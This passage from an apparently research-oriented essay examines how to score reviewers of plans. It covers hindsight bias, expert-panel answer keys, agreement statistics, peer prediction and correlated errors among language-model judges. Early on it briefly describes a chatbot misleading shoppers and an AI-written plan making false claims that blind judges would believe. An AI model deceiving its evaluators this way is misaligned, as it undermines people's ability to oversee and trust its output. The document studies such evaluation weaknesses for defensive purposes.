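| Regret rate (based on returned purchases) | 64% | 23% |

The first row shows a risk of relying on blind judges. People rated the two chatbots almost identically until they learned the truth, although one had led them into far worse purchases. A judge who reads an AI-written plan without knowing its outcome is in a similar position. If the plan includes a claim that the supplier has confirmed the delivery dates, the judge will probably believe it, whether or not it is true.

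However, the outcomes in this study were unusually simple. In training, a language model simulated them. In the study with people, participants learned whether a product, such as a television, had a certain feature, but they did not have to use the product. Luck played no part, because the product listing had contained this information all along. A merger or a vaccination campaign can go wrong for reasons that nobody had information about beforehand. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that longer processes with several stages would need a more elaborate method.

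They also prove that the error from stopping early shrinks as the judge sees further ahead, assuming that later results count for less. If each step counts for a fraction *γ* of the one before, the error after *N* steps is at most *γ* to the power *N* + 1 times the largest possible difference between two courses of action. After 50 steps, that limit is about 0.5% of the largest difference if *γ* = 0.9, but about 60% if *γ* = 0.99. A judge who cares nearly as much about distant harms as about early ones therefore has to look much further ahead, and judging too early can miss the same things that a proxy outcome misses.

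### Using the outcome for one question and not the other

Fischhoff's results and those of Liang and colleagues conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different questions. The shoppers needed to know whether they had got what they wanted, and they could learn that from the result. A judge deciding whether a reviewer should have foreseen a problem has to assess the evidence available at the time, and knowing the result makes that harder.

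The hindsight value also differs from hindsight in Fischhoff's sense, because it averages over the results that are possible according to a model, whereas his students knew of a single result. Such an average is close to measuring what a flaw affects, since a flaw makes a plan's expected result worse.

In the marketplace, a shopper who checked the product listing before buying would have caught the lie without waiting for the result. Researchers can protect blind judges from false claims in the same way, by giving them independent evidence, such as the supplier's own emails, to compare with the plan. They should collect this evidence before the plan starts, or at least without knowing how it ended. Otherwise they will tend to choose documents that seem important because of the result.

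A study could then divide the work between people who know the result and people who don't. Before the plan runs, the researchers store the reviewer's objections and probabilities, so nobody has to rely on memory. Afterwards, investigators who know the result work out what went wrong and why. Suppose they find that a festival lost its power because the generator was too small. The researchers list this with other problems that could have occurred but didn't, such as a late licence or a flooded car park, and describe them all in similar detail. Judges who don't know the result read the list alongside the original file and decide whether a careful reviewer would have raised each problem. The generator counts as a missed flaw only if the judges decide that a careful reviewer would have raised it and the actual reviewer didn't.

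None of these experiments tested that procedure, and the judges may still disagree. The procedure would also miss some flaws, because investigators can't trace a harm that hasn't appeared yet. But it would let researchers use what they learn from carrying out a plan without penalising the reviewer for not knowing it in advance. If the festival's generator was too small only because the organisers added a second stage after the review, the judges wouldn't find that stage in the file, and the reviewer wouldn't lose marks for missing the problem.

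## Can a panel of experts write the answer key?

Judges can decide from the original file whether a careful reviewer would have raised a problem, without anyone carrying out the plan. Researchers could therefore ask experts to look for flaws in advance and use their list as the answer key. This is faster than waiting for results, and it works for plans that are too dangerous to try. But the key records what the experts believe is wrong with a plan, and experts often disagree.

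### How a panel writes a key

In a sensible procedure, several experts first read each plan separately and write down every flaw they see. They shouldn't talk yet, because a confident colleague could sway them. The researchers merge the notes into one unsigned list of possible flaws. Each expert then rates every item against a rubric, a fixed set of criteria such as whether the plan's author could have known about the problem and how much harm it would do. Where the ratings differ, the experts discuss the item or an extra expert decides, which researchers call adjudication. The accepted items form the answer key.

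Finding flaws and judging them should be separate steps. *Registered report protocol*, the plan for a study of grant reviewers, points out that some disagreement is desirable because no reviewer can have a complete overview of a field. If each of three experts independently has a 50% chance of noticing a particular flaw, there is an 88% chance that at least one will notice it, but only a 50% chance that two or more will. A key that kept only flaws that at least two experts noticed unprompted would omit many of the flaws the panel found. It is better to show all three experts each possible flaw and ask whether it is real.

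### Correcting agreement for chance

The share of plans on which two experts agree can look high even if they are guessing. If both call nearly every plan sound, they will nearly always agree. Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

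NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, provides a real example. In 2014 its organisers sent about a tenth of the submitted papers to two separate committees. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, report the decisions on the 166 papers that completed the process:

| | Committee 1 accepts | Committee 1 rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Committee 2 accepts | 22 | 22 |
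| Committee 2 rejects | 21 | 101 |

The committees agreed on 123 papers, or 74%. But each rejected about three quarters of the papers, and two committees that rejected papers at random at those rates would agree 61% of the time. Kappa is therefore (0.74 − 0.61) ÷ (1 − 0.61), or about 0.33.

The organisers repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the committees disagreed on 203 of them, a kappa of about 0.34. Authors withdrew 118 papers after seeing the reviews, and these are counted as agreements. Without them, kappa is 0.31. In both years, about half of the papers that one committee accepted would not have been accepted by the other.

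Chance correction matters most when flaws are rare. In 2021, reviewers could also flag a paper for ethical concerns, which is closer to looking for flaws in a plan. One set of committees flagged 23 papers and the other 22, but only 3 papers were on both lists. The two sets agreed on 96% of papers because neither flagged most of them, but kappa was only 0.11.

Even a high kappa doesn't show that the experts are right. Cortes and Lawrence imagine two committees that accept papers based on how many references they contain, which would make the committees consistent but wrong. Disagreement does set a minimum for the error rate. If every paper in the 2021 experiment had a correct verdict, exactly one committee would be wrong in each of the 203 disagreements, so the committees' average error rate would be at least 11.5%. Disagreement doesn't set a maximum, because both committees may have been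 wrong about the papers they agreed on.

Averaging the scores of more experts should help, but perhaps less than it would if their opinions were independent. Cortes and Lawrence estimate that, after correcting for how generous each reviewer was, about half the variation in scores came from a view of the paper that reviewers shared and half from individual opinion. If individual opinions were independent, the averages of two groups of three reviewers should correlate at about 0.75, but the two committees' averages correlated at 0.55. One possible reason is that reviewers on the same committee influenced one another.

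### Agreement within a panel and between panels

A study of NIH grant applications shows how misleading agreement within a panel can be. Elizabeth Pier, Molly Carnes and colleagues recreated the agency's review process with 43 reviewers and 25 real applications. NIH slides (2017) report the results as Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that allows more than two raters. By convention, scores are reliable if alpha is at least 0.8.

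| Scores compared | Alpha |
|---|---|
| Individual reviewers, before discussion | 0.08 |
| Reviewers in the same panel, after discussion | 0.67 |
| Different panels, after discussion | −0.05 |

Members of each panel agreed more with each other after discussion, but different panels still didn't reach the same answers. Researchers should therefore measure agreement before any discussion and, ideally, have a second panel write a key for some of the same plans.

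*Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great* (Hamilton, 2018), a university article about the research, quotes one explanation, which is that individual reviewers were consistent but different reviewers turned the same number of weaknesses into different scores. That is a reason to record flaws instead of overall marks. Doing so wouldn't have removed all the disagreement, because the reviewers' written critiques didn't agree either.

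These applications were unusually hard to tell apart. The NIH had eventually funded all of them, some immediately and the rest after revision, according to Biocompare's *Study Recommends Modified Lottery for NIH Grant Funding*. A narrow range of quality lowers agreement for the same reason that screening weakens correlations. *An experimental study of simulated grant peer review* cites seven earlier studies with reliabilities from 0.00 to 0.50, several of which covered only a narrow range. It also cites newer analyses of the full range, which found reliabilities of about 0.6. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, which covers a large European research programme, describes agreement as very high. A panel should agree more on plans that range from hopeless to excellent than it did on the NIH's good and very good applications.

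Choosing different experts may not help much. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, analysed 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders and tested whether agreement depended on factors such as the reviewers' experience and expertise. Most of the effects were small.

Panels might at least agree about bad plans. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, pairs of reviewers agreed on whether an application deserved funding for 81–82% of the poorer applications, but for only 33–35% of the best. Such figures can overstate agreement, because when most applications fail, two reviewers will often reject the same one by chance. At NeurIPS in 2014, the second committee rejected 82% of the papers that the first had rejected, but would have rejected 73% by chance.

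Citations offer slightly better evidence. Cortes and Lawrence found that review scores did not correlate significantly with later citations among accepted papers, but did among rejected papers that appeared elsewhere. They concluded that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. Citations are a proxy for quality, but if the conclusion is right, it is encouraging for studies of flaws.

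### Rubrics drawn from research papers

A rubric breaks one large judgment into smaller ones, which should make experts easier to compare. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) used rubrics to train an AI model, Qwen3-30B, to write research plans. For each of thousands of published papers, a language model described the research goal and listed features that a good plan should have, and a second model cut the list to ten. Qwen3-30B then wrote plans for these goals, and a frozen copy of it graded them. For each item on the list, the grader checked whether the relevant part of the plan broke any of seven general guidelines, such as a ban on vague proposals. The reward was the share of items that passed.

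To test the result, 25 machine-learning experts compared plans from the original and trained models for 100 goals. Three experts judged each pair, and each had 45 minutes per judgment. They preferred the trained model's plan 70% of the time and gave it an average score of 7.89 out of 10, against 7.31 for the original. They expected the trained model's plan to lead to better research results in 73% of judgments, but considered it the more feasible plan in only 36%. They also rated 84% of the rubric items as necessary for a good plan.

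When the three experts were unanimous, they favoured the trained model 31 times and the original twice. Chance would produce about this much agreement. If every expert had a 70% chance of preferring the trained model's plan regardless of the goal, about 34 of the 100 goals would be unanimous in its favour and 3 against (ignoring ties). The study is good evidence that experts liked the trained model's plans more on average, but it gives little reason to trust a panel's verdicts on particular pairs of plans, which would make up the answer key.

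The majority verdict of three AI judges matched the experts' majority on 69% of goals, with a kappa of 0.30. They agreed less on individual rubric items. When the experts thought a plan satisfied an item, the AI judges agreed only 22% to 49% of the time, depending on the judge and the plans. Goel and colleagues say the experts tended to give credit for anything a plan addressed, even imperfectly. Two groups can therefore apply the same rubric and produce very different answer keys.

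Goel and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that nobody carried out any of the plans. They consider expert preference a useful proxy when the AI's job is to assist researchers. But the experts were only forecasting when they judged that the trained model's plans would give better results. In the study where people carried out research ideas, the AI ideas lost their early lead.

Hindsight may also have biased the rubrics, because the model that wrote them could see the finished papers. For example, one goal was to improve the instructions that AI models receive for using software tools. Under its rubric, the system should decide when to stop editing by comparing consecutive versions. Other stopping rules are also sensible, but a strict grader could mark a plan down for using one.

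### Rubrics for medical decisions

Doctors face a similar problem when they assess decisions about treatment, which often have no single right answer. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) wrote rubrics for five cases based on real patients. Two generalists, two specialists and a member of the research team revised each rubric over several rounds, and the researchers then tried the rubrics on two pilot groups. The rubrics gave points for every answer the panel considered reasonable, so a score of 40% was neither a pass nor a fail.

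In the trial, 92 physicians worked through the cases, receiving new information in stages. Half could use GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, as well as their usual resources. Those with GPT-4 averaged 43.0%, compared with 35.7% for the others. The estimated gap was 6.5 points after allowing for differences between physicians and cases. GPT-4 alone scored 43.7%.

Two graders who didn't know which group a physician was in marked each case. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.80 overall but only 0.58 on one of the cases. They agreed far more than the NeurIPS committees did. But the graders all used the same rubric, so their agreement is evidence that they applied it consistently, not that another panel of five would have written a similar one.

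The published version of the trial, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), acknowledges that wrong answers lost no points. Such a score resembles a detection rate reported without a false-alarm rate. Longer answers also tended to score higher, and adjusting for length reduced the difference between the groups from 6.5 points to 3.7. A similar rubric would reward plan reviewers for listing every objection they could think of.

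Both studies graded whoever wrote the plan. To score reviewers instead, a panel would apply the rubric to existing plans and treat each failed item as a flaw for reviewers to find. The panel should also list alternatives it would accept. *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management*, a study of an AI system that plans treatment, asks the doctors and the AI about other acceptable plans and competing priorities. A panel could answer the same questions.

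### Weighting experts by their record

So far every expert's opinion has counted equally. Roger Cooke, a mathematician, developed a method that gives more weight to experts who do well on questions with known answers. For a panel judging building plans, the questions might ask how many weeks late various past projects finished. Experts answer each question with three numbers, which they think the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below.

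If an expert's probabilities are accurate, about 1 answer in 20 should fall below the lowest value, 9 between the lowest and the middle, 9 between the middle and the highest, and 1 above the highest. The calibration score is the probability that an expert with accurate probabilities would get a pattern at least this far from the ideal. Here are two invented experts who have each answered 20 questions:

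| | Below lowest value | Lowest to middle | Middle to highest | Above highest value | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 1 | 9 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| Expert E | 2 | 8 | 9 | 1 | 0.83 |
| Expert F | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.0001 |

Expert F is overconfident, since half the answers fell outside ranges that should have contained 90% of them. A second score rewards narrow ranges, because otherwise experts could do well by giving very wide ones. Hanea and Nane explain in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model* that the two scores combine to give each expert's weight. They call the method "fairly demanding".

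Choosing a panel by reputation is risky. Colson and Cooke report in *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts* that fewer than a third of the experts were statistically accurate across 33 applications of the method between 2006 and 2015. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* reports that weighting experts by performance beat weighting them equally in 32 of the 33 studies.

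That 32 out of 33 is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers set the weights and tested them on the same questions. They can rarely test a panel on the quantities they want to know, since those usually stay unknown. Instead, they can cross-validate by setting the weights on some of the questions with known answers and testing them on the rest. In *Out-of-Sample Validation for Structured Expert Judgment of Asian Carp Establishment*, a study of whether invasive fish would settle in Lake Erie, the advantage of performance weights shrank on new questions but didn't disappear.

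Cooke (2013), in *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model*, notes that other researchers have tried cross-validation on his database. Critics reasonably object to testing experts' weights on the same questions used to set them, but splitting a short list of questions leaves fewer answers for setting the weights. Weighting experts by their performance probably helps somewhat, although Cooke co-wrote some of the main evidence for it.

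For plan review, a bigger doubt is whether the questions with known answers test the right skill. Someone who can accurately estimate how late building projects finish may still fail to notice that a particular plan has no ground survey. Researchers could include old plans with well-documented flaws among the questions, if they can find enough.

### Forecasts and valuations

Experts can agree completely about what a plan will do and still disagree about whether it is flawed. Goh and colleagues give the example of a two-centimetre growth in a hospital patient's lung. Doctors who agree on the chance of cancer might recommend an immediate biopsy for a patient unlikely to come back, but a scan for one reluctant to have an invasive procedure. Recommending the scan depends on what the patient wants, which doctors can't determine from medical expertise.

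A panel can handle this by asking about forecasts and values separately. Suppose that a town plans to build a flood wall that would destroy its river beach. Without the wall, all three experts put the chance of a serious flood over the next 20 years at 30%. Each expert also states how bad a flood and the loss of the beach would be, on a scale where a flood is −100. The net value of the wall is the reduction in flood risk times 100, minus the cost of losing the beach:

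| | Flood risk with the wall | Value of losing the beach | Net value of the wall | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 10% | −10 | 20 − 10 = +10 | Sound |
| Expert 2 | 10% | −30 | 20 − 30 = −10 | Flaw |
| Expert 3 | 25% | −10 | 5 − 10 = −5 | Flaw |

The panel would vote two to one that the wall is a flaw, but the two experts in the majority have unrelated reasons. Expert 3 doubts that the wall will work, and an engineer's report might settle that. Expert 2 accepts that it will work but cares more about the beach, and no report could show that preference to be mistaken.

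The researchers should first settle the forecast as well as they can, perhaps with Cooke's weights. If the panel's final figure is 10%, the wall is a flaw for anyone who rates losing the beach as worse than −20. The values should come from people with a right to decide, such as the town's residents or councillors, who can rate a flood and a lost beach without reading the plan. The researchers then tell reviewers which values to apply, so nobody loses marks for holding different ones. If the residents are divided, the researchers should mark the wall as contested in the key and leave it out of both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate.

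None of the studies in this section did all of this. Goel and colleagues came closest, by asking experts which plan would lead to better results and, separately, which was more feasible. But the question about better results still combines a forecast of what each plan would lead to with a judgment of how good that would be.

### Flaws that the panel misses

A reviewer who is better than the panel will be marked down for it. Suppose a panel reads 1,000 plans, of which 200 are flawed. It finds 160 of the flawed plans and wrongly lists 40 sound ones as flawed. A reviewer who never makes a mistake would have a detection rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5% against this key, while one who makes exactly the same mistakes as the panel would have a detection rate of 100% and no false alarms.

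Expert groups miss problems that other expert groups find. Beygelzimer and colleagues describe cases in which one NeurIPS committee found an incorrect proof or a very similar earlier paper and the other didn't. Four papers that one committee had accepted were ultimately rejected because of what the organisers considered a fatal flaw.

Researchers can let reviewers appeal when the answer key omits their objections. After the review, the researchers collect all the objections that were left out, remove the names, mix in some they know to be false, and ask the panel to judge them all. Recognising a flaw is usually easier than finding it, so the panel should accept many of the good objections. The false ones show whether the panel is accepting anything that sounds plausible.

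But experts may not change their minds. Beygelzimer and colleagues showed senior committee members the other committee's reviews of papers on which the two had disagreed. The members said the other committee had been right in only 7% of responses, stood by their own committee's decision in 45%, and said the paper could have gone either way in 48%. An appeal should therefore go to experts who didn't help write the key.

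An appeal also can't help if nobody on the panel understands the plan. The experts may reject a correct objection because they can't follow it, or agree that the plan is sound because none of them can see the problem, and kappa could be high in either case. Goel and colleagues faced a similar limit with AI graders. They could use a stronger model to check a weaker one during development, but they point out that developers of the most capable models have no stronger model and would need human experts. If the human experts can't understand the plan either, it has no reliable key. Panellists should at least mark the steps they couldn't follow, so the researchers can report those plans separately instead of counting them as sound.

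## Can reviewers be scored without an answer key?

When nobody can write a reliable answer key for a plan, researchers can still study how reviewers' judgments relate to one another. Latent-class models and capture-recapture use patterns of agreement between reviewers. Peer-based scoring pays reviewers according to what other reviewers report. Consistency checks compare one reviewer's answers to several related questions. All of these methods work even if the plan is never carried out, but each depends on an assumption that is hard to test without a key.

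### Inferring error rates from agreement

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each observer's error rates when nobody knows the right answers. They had patient records in mind, but the same method works for plans:

1. Give each plan a rough probability of being flawed, such as the share of reviewers who flagged it.
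2. Treat these probabilities as a provisional answer key, and use it to calculate each reviewer's detection and false-alarm rates. A plan with a 70% probability counts as 0.7 of a flawed plan and 0.3 of a sound one.
3. Use those rates, and the overall share of flawed plans, to recalculate the probability that each plan is flawed.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose that step 2 gives reviewer A a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, gives B and C 60% and 30%, and puts the share of flawed plans at 20%. If only A flags a plan, step 3 gives it a 42% chance of being flawed:

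(0.2 × 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.7) ≈ 0.42

If B and C flag a plan and A doesn't, the plan has only a 10% chance of being flawed, even though it would count as flawed by majority vote. The method gives A's verdicts more weight than B's or C's, based only on where the three reviewers' verdicts agree and disagree.

Scoring reviewers without an answer key requires at least three reviewers if all the plans come from one source. Lewis and Torgerson (2012) explain why in *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals*. Three reviewers can produce eight patterns of verdicts on a plan. Since the total number of plans is fixed, the data contain seven independent counts. There are also seven unknowns: the share of flawed plans and two error rates for each reviewer. Two reviewers produce only three independent counts for five unknowns.

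*Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (Hui and Walter, 1980) gives a method that works with only two reviewers. If the same two reviewers also judge a second group of plans, the data contain three more counts but only one more unknown, the share of flawed plans in the second group, for a total of six counts and six unknowns. The two groups must have different shares of flawed plans, because otherwise the second group only adds more of the same data. Lewis and Torgerson warn that the method can still do very badly when the shares are different but similar.

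Hui and Walter tried the method on two skin tests for tuberculosis, using results from 555 people in a school district and 1,322 in a sanatorium study. They estimated that 2.7% of the first group and 71.7% of the second had the disease, and that one test missed 3.4% of cases and the other 3.1%. These miss rates were close to the 3.0% and 3.3% found among 362 patients whose tuberculosis a laboratory culture had confirmed.

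The same data fit a second solution equally well, in which the sick and healthy groups are swapped and both tests are usually wrong. If 20% of plans are flawed, a reviewer who flags 60% of the flawed plans and 10% of the sound ones produces the same data as one who flags 10% of the flawed plans and 60% of the sound ones when 80% are flawed. Researchers have to rule out the second solution by assuming the reviewers are better than chance.

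Hui and Walter also assume that each test has the same error rates in both groups. This is a problem for plan review, where first drafts and revised plans would be a natural pair of groups because revision removes flaws. Revision probably removes the obvious flaws, so reviewers will catch a smaller share of those that remain.

### Why independent errors matter

Both methods assume that reviewers' errors are independent once we know whether a plan is flawed. If one reviewer misses a flaw, another must be no more likely than usual to miss it. Hui and Walter thought this reasonable for tests with "unrelated bases", such as an X-ray and a blood test, although their own example used two skin tests. Plan reviewers often have similar training and read the same document, so they are likely to miss the same flaws.

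Suppose that three reviewers read 1,000 plans, of which 200 are flawed. In 100 of these, any of the reviewers could notice the flaw, and each catches 80%, independently of the others. In the other 100, the flaw is invisible to all three. They treat these plans just like the 800 sound ones, and each flags 10% of them for unrelated reasons. A latent-class model will give these estimates for each reviewer, apart from sampling error:

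| | Truth | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed plans | 200 | 100 |
| Detection rate | 45% | 80% |
| False-alarm rate | 10% | 10% |

The model fits the data perfectly, so no statistical test of the fit would reveal a problem. It has correctly sorted the plans into two groups that reviewers treat differently, but the groups differ in whether the plans have visible flaws, not in whether they work.

Statisticians disagree about whether to use such models. Pepe and Janes (2005), in *Insights into Latent Class Analysis*, derived formulas for three tests, showed that the estimates have no basis when independence fails, and advised against using the approach in practice. A later simulation study, *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, also found that wrongly assuming independence biases the estimates, but that this was still much better than treating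 one imperfect test as always right. By analogy, a latent-class model may be a poor substitute for a good answer key but still better than scoring everyone against the most senior reviewer.

Researchers can add terms to the model for errors that tend to occur together. Lewis and Torgerson point out that each term uses up one of the independent counts, so the study needs more reviewers or more groups of plans. Choosing the right terms also takes a lot of data. *Latent Class Analysis*, an article on tests for the parasitic disease schistosomiasis, cites research showing that two common forms of dependence are very hard to tell apart with ten or fewer tests. It suggests establishing the truth for some of the cases instead, which is sensible but means writing part of an answer key.

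### Estimating the flaws that nobody found

Capture-recapture estimates how many flaws a document contains, including those that no reviewer found. Ecologists developed it to count animals. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and see what share of the next catch is marked. Software engineers have also used it for inspections, in which several people read the same document separately.

Suppose that A finds 12 flaws in a plan and B finds 10, and that 6 of these are the same. B found half of A's flaws. If B also found half of all the flaws, then B's 10 are half the total:

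Estimated flaws = (12 × 10) ÷ 6 = 20

Together they found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different flaws, so about 4 remain undiscovered. We can also use the estimated total of 20 to calculate each reviewer's detection rate without a full list of the flaws: 60% for A (12 of 20) and 50% for B (10 of 20).

Now suppose the plan contains another 20 flaws that neither reviewer could have noticed, perhaps because neither knows employment law. A still finds 12, B still finds 10, and the overlap is still 6, so the estimate stays at 20. But the plan has 40 flaws, 24 of them unseen, and the true detection rates are 30% for A and 25% for B.

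A milder version of this error is hard to avoid, because reviewers tend to find the same obvious flaws, which increases the overlap and lowers the estimate. Specialists cause the opposite error. If A mostly checks the budget and B mostly checks the engineering, they might find only 2 of the same flaws, and the estimate would rise to 60.

The calculation also assumes that everything on either list is a real flaw. If 2 of A's 12 are false alarms that B didn't share, the correct estimate is (10 × 10) ÷ 6, or about 17. Somebody has to remove the false alarms and decide whether "the schedule is too tight" and "the permits will take longer than this" are the same flaw. These decisions matter a lot with numbers this small, since an overlap of 5 instead of 6 would raise the estimate from 20 to 24.

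Researchers can reasonably use capture-recapture to decide whether a plan needs another reviewer, since a small overlap in what the reviewers found suggests there is more to find. A large overlap is much weaker evidence that they have found nearly everything.

### Paying reviewers according to their peers

Unlike latent-class models and capture-recapture, peer-based scoring is also meant to give reviewers a reason to work hard and answer honestly. The simplest version pays two reviewers whenever their verdicts match, but both could then earn the maximum by calling every plan sound. Peer prediction refers to a family of more carefully designed rules that reward a report for how much it helps predict other people's reports.

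Under Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, each reviewer gives a verdict and predicts how many others will give the same one. Reviewers earn a bonus if their verdict is more common than the group predicted. If reviewers expect 15% of the group to call a plan flawed and 30% do, those 30% earn the bonus. The idea is that reviewers who have noticed a flaw tend to expect more of the group to call the plan flawed than other reviewers do, so reviewers gain on average by saying what they think. According to *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021), Frank and colleagues found in 2017 that the method made answers to online surveys more honest. But honest verdicts won't reveal a flaw that none of the reviewers has noticed.

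Karger and colleagues proposed a simpler rule. In reciprocal scoring, researchers divide forecasters into separate teams and pay each forecaster according to how close her forecast is to the median forecast of the other team. For reviewers who state the probability that a plan will fail, one such rule would be:

Payment = $100 × (1 − (*p* − *m*)²)

Here *p* is the reviewer's probability and *m* is the other team's median. If she says 70% and the other team's median is 60%, she receives $99. If she says 20% instead, she receives $84. She maximises her expected payment by stating the median she expects.

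In the model that Karger and colleagues use, each forecaster has a separate piece of evidence about the truth, and these pieces are right on average. A forecaster's best guess about what others will say is therefore the same as her honest best guess about the truth. The rule suits plan review because it needs no outcome, so researchers can score forecasts about rejected plans as easily as forecasts about approved ones. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock suggest extending it to other subjects that are hard to score objectively, such as how much a proposed safeguard would help.

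### Experiments with reciprocal scoring

Karger and colleagues first tested the method on questions that did have answers. In early June 2021, 1,284 people made ten forecasts about the end of the month, on subjects such as oil prices, the weather and COVID-19 cases. The researchers randomly told them one of three things: that $100 prizes would go to the forecasts closest to the actual results, that the prizes would go to those closest to the forecasts of an expert panel, or that winners would be drawn by lot. These are the median errors on a standardised scale, where lower is better:

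| Basis for prizes | Error of the middle estimate | Error across the full range of estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Actual results | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Expert panel's forecasts | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Random draw | −0.34 | −0.32 |

People trying to match the experts made forecasts almost as accurate as those of people trying to match reality. They did slightly but significantly worse on the second measure. Both groups clearly beat the people whose prizes depended on luck.

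This is good evidence that reciprocal scoring motivates people to make an effort. But a study of reviewers needs scores that pick out the best forecasters, and the result doesn't show that these scores do, because the researchers compared groups and measured their accuracy against the actual results.

In the second study, two teams of about a dozen forecasters with excellent records predicted how many Americans would die from COVID-19 in 2020 and 2021, and how 13 policies, such as a mask mandate, would change that number. The teams didn't communicate, but they ranked the policies' effects on 2020 deaths in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.83.

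Despite their agreement, their median forecasts of the overall death toll were too low. In August 2020 their combined median forecast for that year was 280,000 deaths, but the reported number was just under 379,000. That was near the 75th percentile of their forecasts, within the range they thought plausible. The 2021 forecast was worse, with a median of about 110,000, when the country had reported almost 317,000 deaths by the end of September. Nobody can check the policy rankings this way, because the policies were hypothetical.

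### Coordinating on a mistake

Karger and colleagues acknowledge that people paid to agree can settle on a careless answer. They imagine Anna, Bob and Charlie forecasting how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Each can answer 0 without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after careful work, and they win a prize only if all three answers match. Agreement on any of the three answers is stable, because nobody can gain by changing only their own answer. If Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the careful work, and the prize is worth the effort, only agreement on the careful answer is stable.

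Their remedy is therefore to recruit people with strong track records. This helps with laziness, but a track record requires questions with known answers, as in Cooke's method for weighting experts. It also doesn't help when careful people make the same mistake.

Suppose that a reviewer sees a fatal flaw in a plan and thinks the plan is 90% likely to fail. She expects the other team to have missed the flaw and to give a median of 10%. Under the payment rule above, she would expect to get $36 if she honestly says 90% and $100 if she says 10%. Karger and colleagues considered this problem and suggested large teams that share information. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of discovering what she knows, there is only a 0.5% chance that they will all miss it. But most plans don't get 50 reviewers. With three people on the other team, the chance that they will all miss it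 is 73%.

In an anonymous survey after the COVID-19 study, seven of the 19 forecasters who completed it said they had sometimes reported something other than what they believed, although the average difference between their reports and their beliefs was small by their own account. The other 12 said they had always reported exactly what they believed.

Paying reviewers for matching their colleagues would also have rewarded the 15 practitioners who predicted the results of A/B tests, because they agreed with one another far more than with the actual results.

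### Shared errors among language models

AI models can be a cheap substitute when there aren't enough people to serve as reviewers or peers, and researchers can collect verdicts from dozens of models made by different companies. But the models make many of the same mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choice among the three wrong answers would give 33%. Errors were more similar between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. More accurate models may therefore be less useful as independent checks on one another.

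Kim and colleagues also used individual models' answers as the key for scoring the other models. This overrated models less accurate than the one used as the key, because shared mistakes counted as correct, and underrated models that were more accurate. Scoring against an expert panel's answers likewise underrates a reviewer who is better than the panel.

More recent results are also discouraging. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Changing the type of AI system may not help much either, since *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that a different kind of AI judge made errors that correlated with those of language models.

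*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) puts a figure on the loss. If *k* judges' errors have an average correlation of *r*, they are worth about this many independent judges:

*k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

The nine models in the study had an average correlation of 0.39, so they were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be equivalent to only about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, that would have happened on fewer than one item.

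These patterns don't prove that the models have a common defect, because some questions may be harder for everybody. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) makes this point about its own data, in which all 32 models disagreed with the human label on 38 items in one dataset. The cause hardly matters for scoring reviewers, because a defect in training and a flaw that is hard for everyone to see both break the independence assumption. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) argues that if models' errors can depend on one another in any way at all, researchers can't use Dawid and Skene's method and can calculate only a range for the error rates.

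Peer prediction has had some success with AI models. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) used it to score three sizes of Llama 3.1, a model family from 2024, with the smaller Mistral-7B as the only expert. Across 85 subject areas, the larger Llama models received higher scores, and scores tended to rise with accuracy. So a weak model can help rank stronger ones, but this ranking was fairly easy because the largest Llama model is about 50 times the size of the smallest. The result also doesn't show that the method would catch a mistake that all the models make.

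Latent-class models, capture-recapture and peer-based scores all treat agreement as a sign of truth, so none of them can detect a blind spot that every reviewer shares. These methods are more trustworthy when the reviewers have very different backgrounds, but researchers cannot tell from the verdicts alone whether the backgrounds differ enough.

### Checking whether a reviewer's answers fit together

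Consistency checks don't rely on other reviewers. They test whether one person's probabilities obey the rules of probability. Suppose that a reviewer of a building plan gives these answers, at different times and mixed in with other questions:

- The permit will be late: 40%
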